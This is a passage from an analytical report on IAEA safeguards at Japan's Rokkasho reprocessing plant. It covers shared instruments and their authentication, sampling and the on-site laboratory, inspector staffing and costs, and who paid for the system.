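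After that, inspectors need only show that the canister stays where it is. Neutron detectors and eight cameras track the transfer carts along two routes to the store. Inside, two cameras overlook the storage pits. A second layer consists of a separate set of neutron detectors at the hatch, the unloading point and the personnel door, a seal on the back door, and another camera. This dual surveillance is meant to reduce or remove the need to remeasure the canisters at each stocktaking. For the less sensitive uranium product, inspectors periodically weigh and test randomly selected bottles, and cameras and seals cover the storage bays.

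Instruments also monitor the waste, since a state could try to hide plutonium in it. After the liquid waste is turned into glass, detectors count the neutrons from curium and compare slow neutrons with fast ones. Water slows neutrons down, so the comparison shows whether a canister holds solid glass or liquid. The IAEA can end safeguards on plutonium in the glass because nobody could practically recover it. Because safeguards can end at this point, cameras and radiation detectors on the route confirm that JNFL does not present the same canister twice.

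More than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems send hundreds of signals to the inspectors. Rokkasho's location partly explains why there are so many systems. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that a plant within easy reach of Vienna could rely more on people and less on unattended equipment. The instruments had to work together by 31 March 2006, when safeguards formally began.

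### Decisions that came too late

The early design information should have allowed the IAEA to ask for changes. But JNFL had already signed contracts that made changes very difficult, and the agency could not yet describe its safeguards approach in detail. The plant followed a French design, which Shirley Johnson, who spent 25 years at the IAEA, described to Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing* as "pretty much cast in stone". Inspectors could add instruments to that design but had little influence over the process itself. Johnson and Ehinger consider the agency's uncertainty understandable that early, but they want future projects to put more work into the safeguards approach while the design can still change.

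Starting early did not prevent every mistake. JNFL's engineers built an exact copy of the input accountability tank at a test facility before making the real one. The finished tank had sheaths around its dip tubes to steady them while the solution was mixed. During trials without nuclear material, air from the tubes collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took a great deal of money and time. Correcting the fault after the first spent fuel arrived would have meant working on a highly radioactive tank. Johnson and Ehinger still recommend building test copies, but with the inspectors taking part in the tests.

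The IAEA also started late on the central software system it needed to gather the instrument readings, the laboratory results and JNFL's declarations, compare them and point out discrepancies. JNFL had already settled how it would format and send its declarations, and had to change both. Johnson and Ehinger conclude that the operator, the state and the IAEA should all specify their data systems while the plant is still being designed. Johnson told Cohen that in full operation the IAEA's central system would replace four or five inspectors.

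Cameras are easy to specify, but examining the pictures took a great deal of inspectors' time, even with improved review software. Ehinger and Johnson think the designers chose cameras in many difficult places where a purpose-built automatic sensor might have worked. A neutron detector at a doorway, for example, produces a signal only when something radioactive passes.

The plant has been delayed so long that its safeguards equipment has aged. The 142 detectors on the glove boxes feed into electronic units that JNFL imported in 2000. *An improvement of maintainability and reliability for Safeguards equipment in RRP* (Tamura and Sampei, 2018) reported that the units' manufacturer had stopped making the components and that JNFL could no longer buy spares. A breakdown could have interrupted both JNFL's material accounts and the inspectors' verification, so the company planned to install a new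 design by 2020. On the current schedule, commercial reprocessing will start at least 27 years after the original units arrived.

### Sharing instruments or owning them

Most of the safeguards equipment at Rokkasho is joint-use, meaning that the IAEA shares it with the state's inspectors, the operator or both. Ehinger and Johnson describe 17 systems by name, not counting the sampling system and the monitoring software. The IAEA shares 16 of them with the Japanese inspectors, and five of those with JNFL as well. The exception is the portable equipment for checking uranium bottles.

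Sharing gauges avoids the need for a second set, which would cost money, take up space and might require more holes in the shielding. JNFL had examined the question during its talks with the IAEA and the Japanese government. According to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), which JNFL wrote with the nuclear company Orano, JNFL saw splitting the signals from its own equipment as a way to make installation and later maintenance cheaper.

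But the IAEA cannot simply trust readings from an instrument owned by the party it is inspecting. It must be sure nobody has altered or replaced the data anywhere between the sensor and its own computer. It must also consider that the state and the operator might work together to defeat a shared system, using what they know about it.

The IAEA secures shared equipment with sealed enclosures, protected cable ducts, encryption and cameras. Inspectors test cables for undeclared connections and compare readings from neighbouring tanks. They also visit or take samples at short notice. Outside specialists must try to break into each system before the agency can rely on it.

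An operator who could see the inspectors' measurements before declaring its own could adjust its figures to match. The IAEA therefore does not normally release its verification data to the operator or the state until it has the operator's declaration. This rule is hard to apply fully to the glove boxes, because the operator prepares its declaration using the same detectors that the inspectors use to check it. An error in the shared calibration would affect both figures equally and would not appear as a discrepancy. To find such an error, the inspectors need the tests with known amounts of plutonium and their independent samples.

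Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho had little or no authentication in their original design. The IAEA had to add it afterwards, which raised their total cost significantly. In one case, inspectors had planned to share JNFL's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but nobody could justify the cost of authenticating it. They now check a random selection of drums with a portable gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes per drum and can detect less than a gram of plutonium. In its guide, the IAEA warns designers that an omission of this kind can rule out using the equipment altogether if it is discovered only after purchase.

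In 2009 Ehinger and Johnson concluded that it might have been more practical and cheaper if the IAEA had owned and controlled the monitoring equipment. A year later they wrote, a little more cautiously, that separate instruments "may be a better choice when possible". Neither paper compares the actual costs, so this is the judgement of two experienced people. It is also compatible with JNFL's view. Sharing saves the operator from accommodating a second instrument, but inspectors do most of the authentication work, so each side may be describing only its own costs.

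Who owns the equipment is also a separate question from who pays for it. Johnson and Ehinger think the IAEA cannot afford all the equipment for a plant of this size, whoever controls it. And some places in the plant will never have room for more than one instrument.

The way the inspectorates monitored the tanks looks like the most useful compromise. They put separate gauges on the 12 vessels where an error would matter most and accepted copied signals from the other 80. The IAEA's guide supports this approach, suggesting that a shared sensor may not need its own authentication if inspectors can check its readings against independent ones. An agency would still have to decide which instruments should be separate and which can be shared before the operator orders any of them.

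### What changed at the J-MOX fuel plant

J-MOX, the fuel factory that JNFL is building beside the reprocessing plant, is designed to make up to 130 tonnes of MOX fuel a year in a fully automatic process. The IAEA started a safeguards project for it in 2005, five years before construction began, and could learn from what had gone wrong at the reprocessing plant.

The main change was in how the parties make decisions. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues), a joint paper by staff of the IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and JNFL, describes a technical committee that the three organisations set up in early 2006. The committee reviews the requirements, conceptual design, test plan, test results and maintenance plan for each piece of shared equipment, and it must approve each stage before the developers can start the next. This procedure is meant to prevent a problem that arose at Rokkasho,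 where the IAEA often discovered what it needed only after the equipment had been built.

The three organisations divided the equipment between them, and each owns and maintains its part. They standardised the components and the data-collection software so that the different systems would work together and cost less to maintain. Several instruments are improved versions of equipment already in use at a smaller Japanese fuel plant, where inspectors had learned its weaknesses. Since 2023 the parties have met by video every two weeks. JNFL shows the IAEA's team three-dimensional models of unbuilt rooms, and together they choose where the detectors will go. In January 2024 an expert who had worked on J-MOX for JNFL joined the IAEA's team, where he reviews drawings and helps the two sides understand each other.

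The plan still resembles Rokkasho in several ways. It includes more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras, although software will evaluate much of the data. It also relies on extensive sharing of instruments, despite the advice to prefer independent ones. The glove boxes are again the hardest case. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States is developing a system for JNFL to measure the powder left inside them. When Chew and colleagues wrote in 2024, 19 years into the project but before installation, the IAEA was still working out how to split the signals securely and authenticate them.

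In its response to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna named the J-MOX monitoring systems among the most notable examples of the country's cooperation. The systems have yet to work in an operating plant. Construction of the plant stopped in 2011, a few months after it began, and work on the main building did not resume until September 2022. The IAEA cannot install its equipment until Japan's nuclear regulator approves the relevant designs, and a single JNFL application covers about 500 pieces of plant equipment, according to JAIF.

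Better coordination has not protected the project from this delay. The IAEA drafted its safeguards approach in 2006 and was revising it in 2024 to match its current objectives for Japan. It had originally budgeted for a 2012 opening, so it had to recalculate for inflation, and any further delay means paying project staff for longer. Equipment already out of the factory needs proper storage, and both hardware and software may be out of date before they are first used. Chew and colleagues consider the risk low for cameras, because the IAEA can send them to other plants and replace them later. Detectors built for a particular glove box at J-MOX will be much harder to use elsewhere.

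## Staffing the site: the laboratory and the resident inspectors

The gauges on Rokkasho's tanks cannot measure how much plutonium the liquid contains, so inspectors need samples and a laboratory that can analyse them before the next balance is due about ten days later. They also need people at the plant who can find out why an instrument has raised an alarm.

### From the tank to the laboratory

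Inspectors take most of their samples through JNFL's automatic system, which Ehinger and Johnson describe. Each sample travels in a "jug", an airless plastic vial inside an outer cartridge. Inspectors load empty jugs into a feeding machine and give JNFL a schedule of the samples they want. On JNFL's command, the machine sends a jug through a network of aluminium pipes to one of 23 sampling benches in six of the plant's buildings. Air drives the jug at 20 metres a second.

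Each sampling bench can sample up to 24 vessels and has a separate needle for each one. The needle pierces the vial's seal, and the vacuum inside draws in the solution. The vial then travels by pneumatic tube to the inspectors' laboratory, so nobody has to carry radioactive liquid through the plant.

The IAEA added an authentication system because a state hiding a diversion could try to swap a jug on the way or connect the bench to a different tank. JNFL already had light-beam sensors in the pipes to check the jugs' route and detect jams, and the inspectors installed their own at strategic points. Their sensors time each flight to the bench and back to the laboratory, and show which jugs go to JNFL's laboratory instead. Inspectors would ask where a jug had been if its flight took two minutes instead of the usual 25 seconds. The system also checks that each sampling point still leads to the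 declared bench.

But inspectors cannot easily surprise the operator. JNFL has their schedule, and inspectors have to plan well ahead because the equipment can sample only a few vessels at once. Johnson and Ehinger consider this a serious limitation for a scheme that relies on random samples at short notice. They also want designers of future plants to re-examine tampering and evaporation, which raises the plutonium concentration of the remaining solution. If 1% of the liquid evaporated from every input sample, the measured concentration would rise by about 1%, as much as the total error the IAEA expects in a yearly balance.

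A plant needs its automatic sampling system from the start. At Tokai, the IAEA concluded that adding an acceptable one later would be too intrusive and expensive.

### What the chemists measure

The laboratory has shielded hot cells for the most radioactive samples, glove boxes for weaker ones and a mass spectrometer, as Naito (2006), in *Nonproliferation Policy and Safeguards R&D Initiatives in Japan*, shows. A mass spectrometer sorts atoms by mass. It gives the ratio of one isotope to another, but not the total amount of either. To get the amount, chemists use isotope dilution: they add a known number of atoms of an isotope that is rare in the sample, known as the spike, and measure the ratio after mixing:

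N = R × S

S is the number of spike atoms, R is the measured ratio of the wanted isotope to the spike, and N is the number of atoms of the wanted isotope. If the chemists add a billion atoms of plutonium-242 and then find five atoms of plutonium-239 for every atom of plutonium-242, the sample contained five billion atoms of plutonium-239. Spent fuel already contains some plutonium-242, so they also measure an unspiked portion to correct for it. Losing a few drops after mixing does not affect the result, because the loss removes both isotopes in the same proportion. The method is slow because uranium-238 and plutonium-238 have almost the same mass, so chemists normally separate the two elements first.

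A faster technique came from a laboratory next to the Karlsruhe plant, now part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It passes X-rays through the solution. Every element absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a particular energy, its K-edge, and the size of the jump shows how much of the element is present:

c = ln(T₁ ÷ T₂) ÷ (Δμ × d)

T₁ and T₂ are the fractions of X-rays that get through just below and just above the edge, Δμ is the jump in absorption per unit of concentration, and d is the sample's thickness. A hybrid version also measures the X-rays that the atoms emit in response, which gives the ratio of uranium to plutonium. Analysts from the centre use the hybrid method to give European inspectors results in near real time.

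Inspectors calculate the mass of plutonium in a tank by multiplying the concentration by the volume from the tank gauges, so a percentage error in either figure produces the same percentage error in the mass. A tank holding 10,000 litres at 2 grams of plutonium per litre contains 20 kg. A volume error of 0.05%, the best the gauges achieved during commissioning, would change that total by 10 grams. A concentration error of 0.5% would change it by 100 grams, so very good gauges are of little use unless the laboratory measures the concentration with equal care.

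The laboratory's results also help inspectors check the by-products that JNFL declares. When Johnson and Ehinger wrote in 2010, neptunium was the only by-product inspectors checked this way, although the method could work for others.

### Why the laboratory is inside the plant

At earlier plants, independent samples usually had to leave the site. At West Valley, the customers' representatives began sending diluted samples to their own laboratories, and the IAEA later adopted the practice. At Karlsruhe, inspectors could use the laboratory next door. For Tokai, an international research programme developed a way to fix tiny samples onto resin beads so they could be sent to distant IAEA laboratories.

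The IAEA's main laboratory for nuclear samples is at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. In a fact sheet, the IAEA (2012) put its load at about 600 samples of nuclear material a year. The Rokkasho laboratory was then analysing about 80 a year and would be able to handle 350 once the plant was in full operation. Sending one plant's 350 samples to Seibersdorf would have increased its load by more than half.

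Even 350 samples a year would give inspectors only 17 or 18 for each balance, if the plant runs for 200 days a year and they draw up a balance every ten days. These samples have to cover the solution going in, the products coming out, the stock in between and the waste. Inspectors cannot sample every tank each time, which is one reason they choose tanks at random.

An on-site laboratory also makes samples easier to handle and results faster. Seibersdorf receives dried samples, while chemists at Rokkasho can work with larger portions of solution and return the waste to the plant. Inspectors keep better control of a sample that never leaves the site, and JNFL avoids most of the packing and paperwork. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the results are as good as Seibersdorf's and arrive promptly, though they give no figure for the turnaround time. With a balance every ten days, a result that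 took weeks would come too late to explain a discrepancy before the next balance.

The disadvantage is that inspectors depend on one small laboratory. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, by JNFL staff (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023), describes the problem. If the laboratory closed while the plant was running, shipping the samples elsewhere would be impractical because there would be too many and each would need preparation. JNFL has therefore agreed to work with the IAEA and Japan's safeguards office to make it possible to analyse the samples in JNFL's own laboratory. But JNFL built that laboratory to control its process and keep its accounts, and inspectors would have to authenticate both the samples and the analysis. This arrangement may be adequate for a short closure, but if the closure lasted months, inspectors would be using the operator's laboratory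 to check the operator's figures for all that time.

Johnson and Ehinger want the IAEA, the state and the operator to decide case by case whether a large plant should have an on-site laboratory.

### Two inspectorates in one laboratory

The IAEA and Japan have run the laboratory together since 2005. Japan takes part through the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation outside the government that gets most of its budget from the state. The NMCC has about 40 chemical analysts, divided between Rokkasho and a second laboratory at Tokai.

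According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the IAEA draws up the sampling plan. Staff of the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) then analyse the samples "jointly or independently", and each organisation evaluates the data separately. The NMCC's *Missions of the NMCC* mentions only independent analysis. The difference matters because two evaluations of one measurement share any error in it. If someone altered the calibration of a shared mass spectrometer, both organisations could reach the same wrong answer.

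Ehinger and Johnson list what a shared laboratory needs to prevent this. Each party must have continuity of knowledge of its samples and analyses, the laboratory must control all its instruments and software, and the parties must agree what data the IAEA will share with the state. They also advise settling early who does what and who pays.

Seibersdorf's scientists receive samples in coded containers and do not know which country they come from. This protection cannot work at Rokkasho, because anyone working inside the plant knows where the samples come from. Seibersdorf also tests its methods on certified reference materials, whose composition is already known, and compares its results with those of other laboratories. These protections can still work at Rokkasho. For example, a reference solution that the IAEA had kept under its own seal would reveal a false calibration.

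### Who inspects

Three organisations share the inspection work. The IAEA has to reach its own conclusion about Japan. The Japan Safeguards Office, part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, represents the state. It coordinates inspections, passes the operators' reports to the IAEA through the foreign ministry and takes part in checks of plant design. NMCC works under the office's instructions and has carried out most of the routine national inspections since 1999.

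National inspectors live near the plant. They and the laboratory staff work from the Rokkasho Safeguards Center, which opened in December 2003, more than two years before safeguards formally began. The safeguards office also has a branch there. NMCC inspectors normally enter the plant at the same time as IAEA inspectors and use the same cameras, seals and measuring equipment. Staff of all three organisations meet every day.

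This arrangement spares JNFL from stopping work twice for the same check, but the IAEA cannot count Japan's inspectors as its own, because they work for the state whose declarations it must verify. Even if NMCC had an inspector on every shift, the IAEA would still need its own person or an instrument it trusted.

### What inspectors do that instruments cannot

Much of the work is routine. Inspectors audit the accounts, count containers and read their numbers, change seals, service cameras and collect data. Some measurements need a person, such as the check on uranium bottles. The inspector picks bottles at random and tells JNFL which ones through the national inspector. JNFL brings them to the measuring point and removes the lids while the inspector sets up a scale and a radiation detector. After weighing each bottle and measuring its enrichment, the inspector watches JNFL return it to the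 store. For crates of waste containing small amounts of plutonium, JNFL provides a list of its measurements and the inspector has some crates measured again.

The operator can prepare a false story more easily for a fixed camera than for inspectors who visit at short notice, because the operator knows what the camera can see.

The resident inspectors' most valuable work is probably explaining what the instruments record. Software can detect that less liquid arrived in one tank than left another, but an inspector then has to find out whether a valve leaked, a gauge failed or the liquid went somewhere else. At Karlsruhe, inspectors came to know the plant well enough to tell a routine operation from one that needed a closer look, and several times they used tank records they had copied out to settle discrepancies. This familiarity is harder to acquire at Rokkasho, which is much larger and more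 automated. It is still useful, because no tank gauge could have shown that Karlsruhe's operator was filtering its samples before analysis.

Staff are also needed to check the quality of the operator's measurements. The IAEA and the Japanese inspectorates have jointly audited JNFL's accounting and chemical analysis, and they plan to keep reviewing the improvements after commercial operation begins.

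### How many people one post requires

At Tokai, the IAEA had one inspector on each of three shifts, which is one continuous post. Such a post takes 1,095 person-days over a full year, but it could take fewer at a plant that runs for only 200 days:

3 person-days × 200 operating days = 600 person-days

The lower figure applies only if inspectors leave the night shifts to instruments when the plant stops. The site still needs monitoring then because the plutonium is still there.

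The number of inspectors needed depends on how many days each one spends in the field. NMCC's 30 qualified inspectors spent 1,810 person-days at Japan's nuclear sites in 2025, or about 60 each. At that rate, a post takes 10 inspectors for 200 days and 18 for the whole year.

These numbers are probably high for a plant with its own resident team. NMCC's inspectors cover the whole country, its staff figure is undated, and with so many Japanese plants idle, they may have had fewer inspections than they could handle. If resident inspectors spent 120 days a year in the plant, the posts would need 5 and 9 people respectively. But covering three shifts a day would still take more than three people, because with only three, none could take a day off.

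The host country's work rules can reduce the number of available staff. Shirley Johnson, the former IAEA inspector, told Cohen that in the 1990s women in Japan were not allowed to work night shifts, although the IAEA's inspectors worked around the clock. The Japanese side eventually accepted women inspectors at night.

### The effort while the plant stands idle

The Nuclear Regulation Authority publishes how many person-days Japan's own inspectors work each year. Its reprocessing category covers three facilities, including Rokkasho and the Tokai plant, which is being dismantled.

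| National person-days | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing, by NMCC | 723 | 711 |
| Reprocessing, by the safeguards office | 1 | 6 |
| Reprocessing, total | 724 | 717 |
| All facilities in Japan | 1,912 | 1,954 |

More than a third of Japan's national inspection effort therefore went to three facilities that were not reprocessing fuel commercially. In 2025 inspectors spent an average of 239 person-days on each of them, compared with about three on each of Japan's 58 power reactors. Stopping production does not remove the material, and at the end of 2025 the three facilities held 30.7 tonnes of plutonium, almost the same as a year earlier. Most of it is probably still in spent fuel, since they also held some 3,500 tonnes of uranium.

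Even if inspectors had spent all 717 person-days at Rokkasho, that would average about two inspectors a day. Covering every shift takes three, so Japan cannot have kept an inspector there around the clock all year.

These figures do not include the IAEA's inspectors. National inspectors usually accompany them, so the IAEA's effort was probably similar. It does not match exactly, because national inspectors sometimes go alone and either side may send more people. The figures also exclude design checks. Japan had 89 of these in 2025, which took 124 person-days, and 79 in 2024, which took 129.

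### The effort at full operation

Ehinger and Johnson give no total in person-days for the plant at full capacity, but the main inspection tasks allow a rough estimate. The safeguards plan requires inspectors on site at all times, so at least one post must be staffed continuously. It also requires a check of the stock about every ten days and a full stocktaking once a year.

For the stock checks, the nearest comparison is a smaller plant at Tokai that makes plutonium fuel. JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, gives about 14 person-days for each monthly check there and about 30 for the yearly stocktaking. Applied to Rokkasho, these figures give:

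| Person-days a year | 200 operating days | All year |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous post | 600 | 1,095 |
| Stock checks every ten days | 280 | 504 |
| Yearly stocktaking | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 910 | 1,629 |

The estimate could be too high or too low. Rokkasho's checks may take less than 14 person-days because fixed detectors measure the powder and each check needs only a few samples. The yearly stocktaking will surely take more than 30 person-days at a plant this large. If the IAEA wanted two people on every shift, perhaps one for the liquid process and one for the powder line, it would need another 600 or 1,095 person-days. These figures cover only the IAEA, and Japan would need a similar number if its inspectors attended everything.

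On the same basis, the central computer system saves a useful but limited amount of work. Johnson estimated that it would replace four or five inspectors. At 60 field days each, that is 240 to 300 person-days a year, at most half of a 200-day post. If she meant four or five people on duty at a time, the saving would be several times larger.

### Distance from Vienna and the training of inspectors

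Rokkasho is remote, so each day of inspection took extra staff time for travel, which is not counted in the person-days. If an inspector from Vienna spent four days travelling for every ten in the plant, a 600-day post would take another 240 days of staff time. The IAEA has had a regional office in Tokyo since 1984, but inspectors on a night shift still have to live near the plant. An instrument has to be shipped there only once, and it records all night. Distance is less of a problem for Japan's inspectors, who are already based next to the plant.

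When an instrument breaks, the IAEA's specialists are far away. Johnson and Ehinger therefore want either inspectors who can diagnose faults themselves or equipment that sends technicians in Vienna enough information to guide the repair. They also suggest keeping spare modules at the plant that an inspector can click into place. They warn that without these measures, maintenance can use up the time that unattended systems were supposed to save.

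Resident inspectors therefore need to understand the plant, its accounts and a large collection of equipment. When Johnson joined the IAEA in 1982, she took a one-year course before her first inspections. Japan has since supported more specialised training. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *実施中のタスク一覧* (2026), a list of current tasks, includes courses on reprocessing for safeguards staff, which began in April 2011, and on-site inspector training at Rokkasho, which began in September 2023. According to the list, Japan has provided technical support for the laboratory since April 2001, four years before joint operation began.

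Training at Rokkasho lets inspectors learn the layout, the equipment and their own procedures before the plant starts up, but they cannot yet see what normal production looks like. The tests with spent fuel ended in 2008, so anyone who joined the IAEA later has never seen the plant dissolve fuel. Earlier inspectors gained that experience at the Tokai plant, but JAEA is now dismantling it.

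## Paying for it: who bore the cost and what share of the IAEA's resources it took

The instruments and inspectors that safeguard Rokkasho will probably cost less than 1% of what Japan expects to spend on the plant over its lifetime. At full operation, however, the plant would take about a tenth of the IAEA's inspection days, a large share for one facility when the agency has 58 power reactors to inspect in Japan alone. Both shares are estimates, and the figures used to calculate them come from different years.

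### What the system cost

The most useful estimate of what Rokkasho's safeguards equipment cost, roughly $75 million, is indirect. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, a survey by independent nuclear experts, proposes a simplified system for safeguarding a large reprocessing plant already operating in a country with nuclear weapons. It estimates that the system would need about $15 million of hardware and software at the start, "about one fifth" of the cost at Rokkasho.

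It is unclear whose spending the $75 million estimate covers. The estimate lists the lack of a full on-site laboratory among the savings compared with Rokkasho, which suggests that the $75 million includes at least some of the laboratory's cost. It probably excludes JNFL's own expenses, such as altering the input tank and building scale models of its equipment, and may also exclude installation. For the simplified system, the host state would pay perhaps $5 million for installation and maintenance, a third of the purchase price. At the same ratio, installation and maintenance at Rokkasho would have cost another $25 million, though these costs vary greatly from country to country.

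In the simplified system, the software that collects and evaluates data would take more than half of the IAEA's initial investment, or over $7.5 million, even though it could reuse development work done for Rokkasho. Rokkasho had to pay for that work because it was the first plant of its kind. The simplified system would also leave out several very expensive instruments for measuring waste.

There is no comparable figure for the laboratory. Ehinger and Johnson warn only that the costs of building and operating a shared laboratory "can be extensive".

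Person-days are the best starting point for estimating the yearly cost of inspection. The simplified scheme needs 200 a year, which the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* describes as one fifth or less of the effort at Rokkasho, so Rokkasho would need 1,000 or more. *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues, 1996) allows 935 for any large reprocessing plant. Both figures are close to the lower of the two estimates in the previous section, 910 for a plant that runs 200 days a year. But the agreement between 935 and 910 is weak evidence, because both include the same 600 person-days for one continuously staffed post.

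The price of a person-day depends on what it includes. The usual figure in 2008 was $2,000, which covered the extra cost of sending an inspector but not administration, equipment or training. Dividing the IAEA's whole safeguards budget of about $100 million by its 10,000 or so person-days gives $10,000. At Rokkasho, the two prices lead to very different totals:

1,000 person-days × $2,000 = $2 million a year

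1,000 person-days × $10,000 = $10 million a year

The lower price is reasonable if the agency already has trained inspectors with time to spare. An agency that has to recruit and train a team for a new plant should expect to pay much closer to the higher price. Over ten years, inspection at Rokkasho would cost $20 million at the lower price, far less than the equipment, and $100 million at the higher price, more than the equipment.

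The simplified scheme is so much cheaper mainly because no inspectors stay at the plant. Three inspectors would make eight five-day visits a year at short notice. Five would spend ten days on the yearly stocktaking, and other work would take 30 person-days. Some gaps between visits would be longer than a month. Under the proposal, this is acceptable because late detection matters much less in a country that already has nuclear weapons. Japan has none, so the IAEA could not have used this schedule at Rokkasho and still met its one-month deadline.

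### A tenth of the agency's effort, under a hundredth of the plant's cost

The table compares these costs with the IAEA's resources and with the cost of the plant. The yearly figures are forecasts for full operation.

| Cost of safeguards | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 IAEA person-days a year | About 10,000 person-days, the IAEA's yearly total in the mid-2000s | 10% |
| $2 million a year (extra cost only) | IAEA safeguards budget of about $100 million | 2% |
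| $10 million a year (full cost) | The same budget | 10% |
| $75 million, once, for equipment | 2.9 trillion yen to build the plant (2017 estimate) | 0.3% |
| $475 million for equipment and 40 years of inspection at full cost | 15.6 trillion yen over the project's lifetime (2025 estimate) | 0.3% |

The two 10% shares are the same finding, because the full cost of a person-day is the budget divided by the number of person-days. If the IAEA kept an inspector on every shift all year, the plant would need about 1,600 person-days, or 16% of the total.

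The IAEA's field effort has grown since then, but probably not enough to change Rokkasho's share much. In 2021, during the pandemic, IAEA staff spent 2,136 days in quarantine. This was just over 14% of their days in the field, which implies a total of about 15,000. Rokkasho's 1,000 days would be 7% of that, or 8% excluding quarantine. The true share is probably a little higher, because the total counts calendar-days in the field, not person-days of inspection.

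The construction cost of 2.9 trillion yen, about $25.7 billion at the time, comes from a July 2017 Japanese news report reproduced by the French anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2017). It was about four times JNFL's first estimate. The lifetime estimate comes from the Nuclear Reprocessing Organization of Japan, which sets the fees for reprocessing. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the organization raised that estimate in 2025, citing the new safety rules, the upkeep of the plant during the latest delay, extra measures for stable operation and changes in the economy, but not safeguards.

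The lifetime share is a rough estimate that assumes 40 years of operation, no inflation in the cost of inspection, and 113 yen to the dollar, the rate in the 2017 report. At 150 yen to the dollar it would be about 0.5%. If Japan's own inspectors cost as much as the IAEA's, the share at 113 yen would be about 0.6%. The plant's cost is uncertain too. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Rokkasho Redux* points out that no third party has analysed JNFL's estimates, and that some of the company's shareholders are also contractors on the project and have no incentive to question cost increases. If the plant ends up costing more than JNFL expects, safeguards will be an even smaller share of the total.

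In the late 1970s, long before Rokkasho, the design study *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle* estimated that equipment to make plutonium plants harder to misuse would add less than 2% to their cost. Personnel costs would rise by less than 10%, even with the largest international presence the study considered.

Operators therefore have a weak case for claiming that the direct costs of inspection on this scale would ruin their business, though an inspection agency may well be unable to afford to inspect such a plant.

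### Who paid

The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL, the plant's operator, shared the cost of the safeguards project. Other governments developed or supplied some of the equipment through their support programmes, which give the IAEA money, experts and technology on top of regular contributions. Ehinger and Johnson describe this division but give no amounts. They conclude that all three parties should contribute to such a project and that the operator should carry the largest burden.

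No general rule determines who pays for what. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (Shea 2006) explains that the operator and the IAEA each pay part of the cost of safeguards at a plant. The state sometimes bills the IAEA for installing equipment. An operator may pass its share on to its customers. JNFL's customers are the electricity companies, so Japanese households may be paying for part of the safeguards through their electricity bills.

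The support programmes are large compared with the IAEA's own budget. About 18 countries had one in 2006. That year the United States gave $19.1 million for safeguards, $14.2 million of it through its support programme. The full $19.1 million was equal to about 16% of the $121.1 million the IAEA had spent on verification in 2005. This money was for safeguards in general, and Rokkasho received only part of it.

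The IAEA probably needed the help because its budget had stopped growing. Dougherty and colleagues report that safeguards spending had stayed at around $65 million a year since 1985. The agency began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, so it had to prepare for its largest task yet with almost no new money. It could not refuse the job, because its agreements with states without nuclear weapons oblige it to apply safeguards there.

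According to Shea, the safeguards department coped with these lean years by giving its inspectors computers, persuading operators to submit their declarations electronically, and basing more staff in regional offices so that they could spend more time inspecting. It also cut inspections it was not obliged to make, such as those in countries with nuclear weapons.

Member states had reasons to resist a larger budget. They had other uses for the money, and some were wary of strengthening an organisation that might one day act against their interests. The IAEA also had to balance any increase for safeguards against its technical aid to members, and the director general refused to cut other programmes to pay for inspections. The safeguards department eventually won a substantial increase, but it took years to convince the agency's board.

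### When the host state pays much of the bill

With Japan's money, the IAEA got a system it could hardly have afforded alone. An equipment bill of $75 million would have been about four-fifths of the $92 million the agency spent directly on safeguards in 2006. Even spread over the 15 years from the opening of the project office to the start of safeguards, the bill would have taken $5 million a year from a budget that was flat for much of that time.

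Japan's support made the IAEA dependent on the country it was inspecting. The agency is legally bound to inspect Rokkasho, but much of Japan's extra support is voluntary. If the government stopped paying its part of the laboratory's costs, for example, the agency would have to find the money elsewhere or lose the timely results it needs for a material balance every ten days. Inspectors who know that their laboratory depends on the host's goodwill may hesitate to press an awkward question, even if the host never threatens to withdraw its support.

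None of the many problems Ehinger and Johnson list suggests that Japan used its money in this way. The IAEA also kept control of what matters most, since it employs its own inspectors and draws its own conclusions. But Ehinger and Johnson do describe the cost of authenticating shared instruments, which made Japan's contribution worth less than it seemed.

Other governments have paid for inspections of their own material. In 1993 the United States placed 12 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme under IAEA safeguards and covered the cost. Between 1996 and 2002 it also funded an office at the IAEA that worked with American and Russian experts on ways to monitor material from dismantled weapons. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, the IAEA's board discussed several ways to finance this monitoring but reached no conclusion. The experts finished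 their technical work, but by then both countries had new governments, and neither went ahead. Lack of money was not the main reason, but the episode shows that an agency can do little with a project that depends on the inspected states' continued support.

Regular contributions are more reliable than voluntary ones, but members do not always pay them. In 1992 the IAEA had approval for a modest budget increase but never received it, because the collapse of the Soviet Union left a large contribution unpaid. The agency faced another payment crisis in 2026. A plant like Rokkasho makes a shortfall harder to manage, because inspectors have to be there on every shift for as long as it runs. The agency would have to save on things it can postpone, such as training, new equipment and optional inspections. A shortfall of a tenth of the safeguards budget would equal the full yearly cost of inspecting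 Rokkasho.

### What twenty such plants would cost

In the 1990s, researchers worked out what would happen if the IAEA had to inspect many large reprocessing plants at once. In 1993 President Clinton had proposed a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. States without nuclear weapons were already under full safeguards, so the new work under the treaty would be in eight countries: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel.

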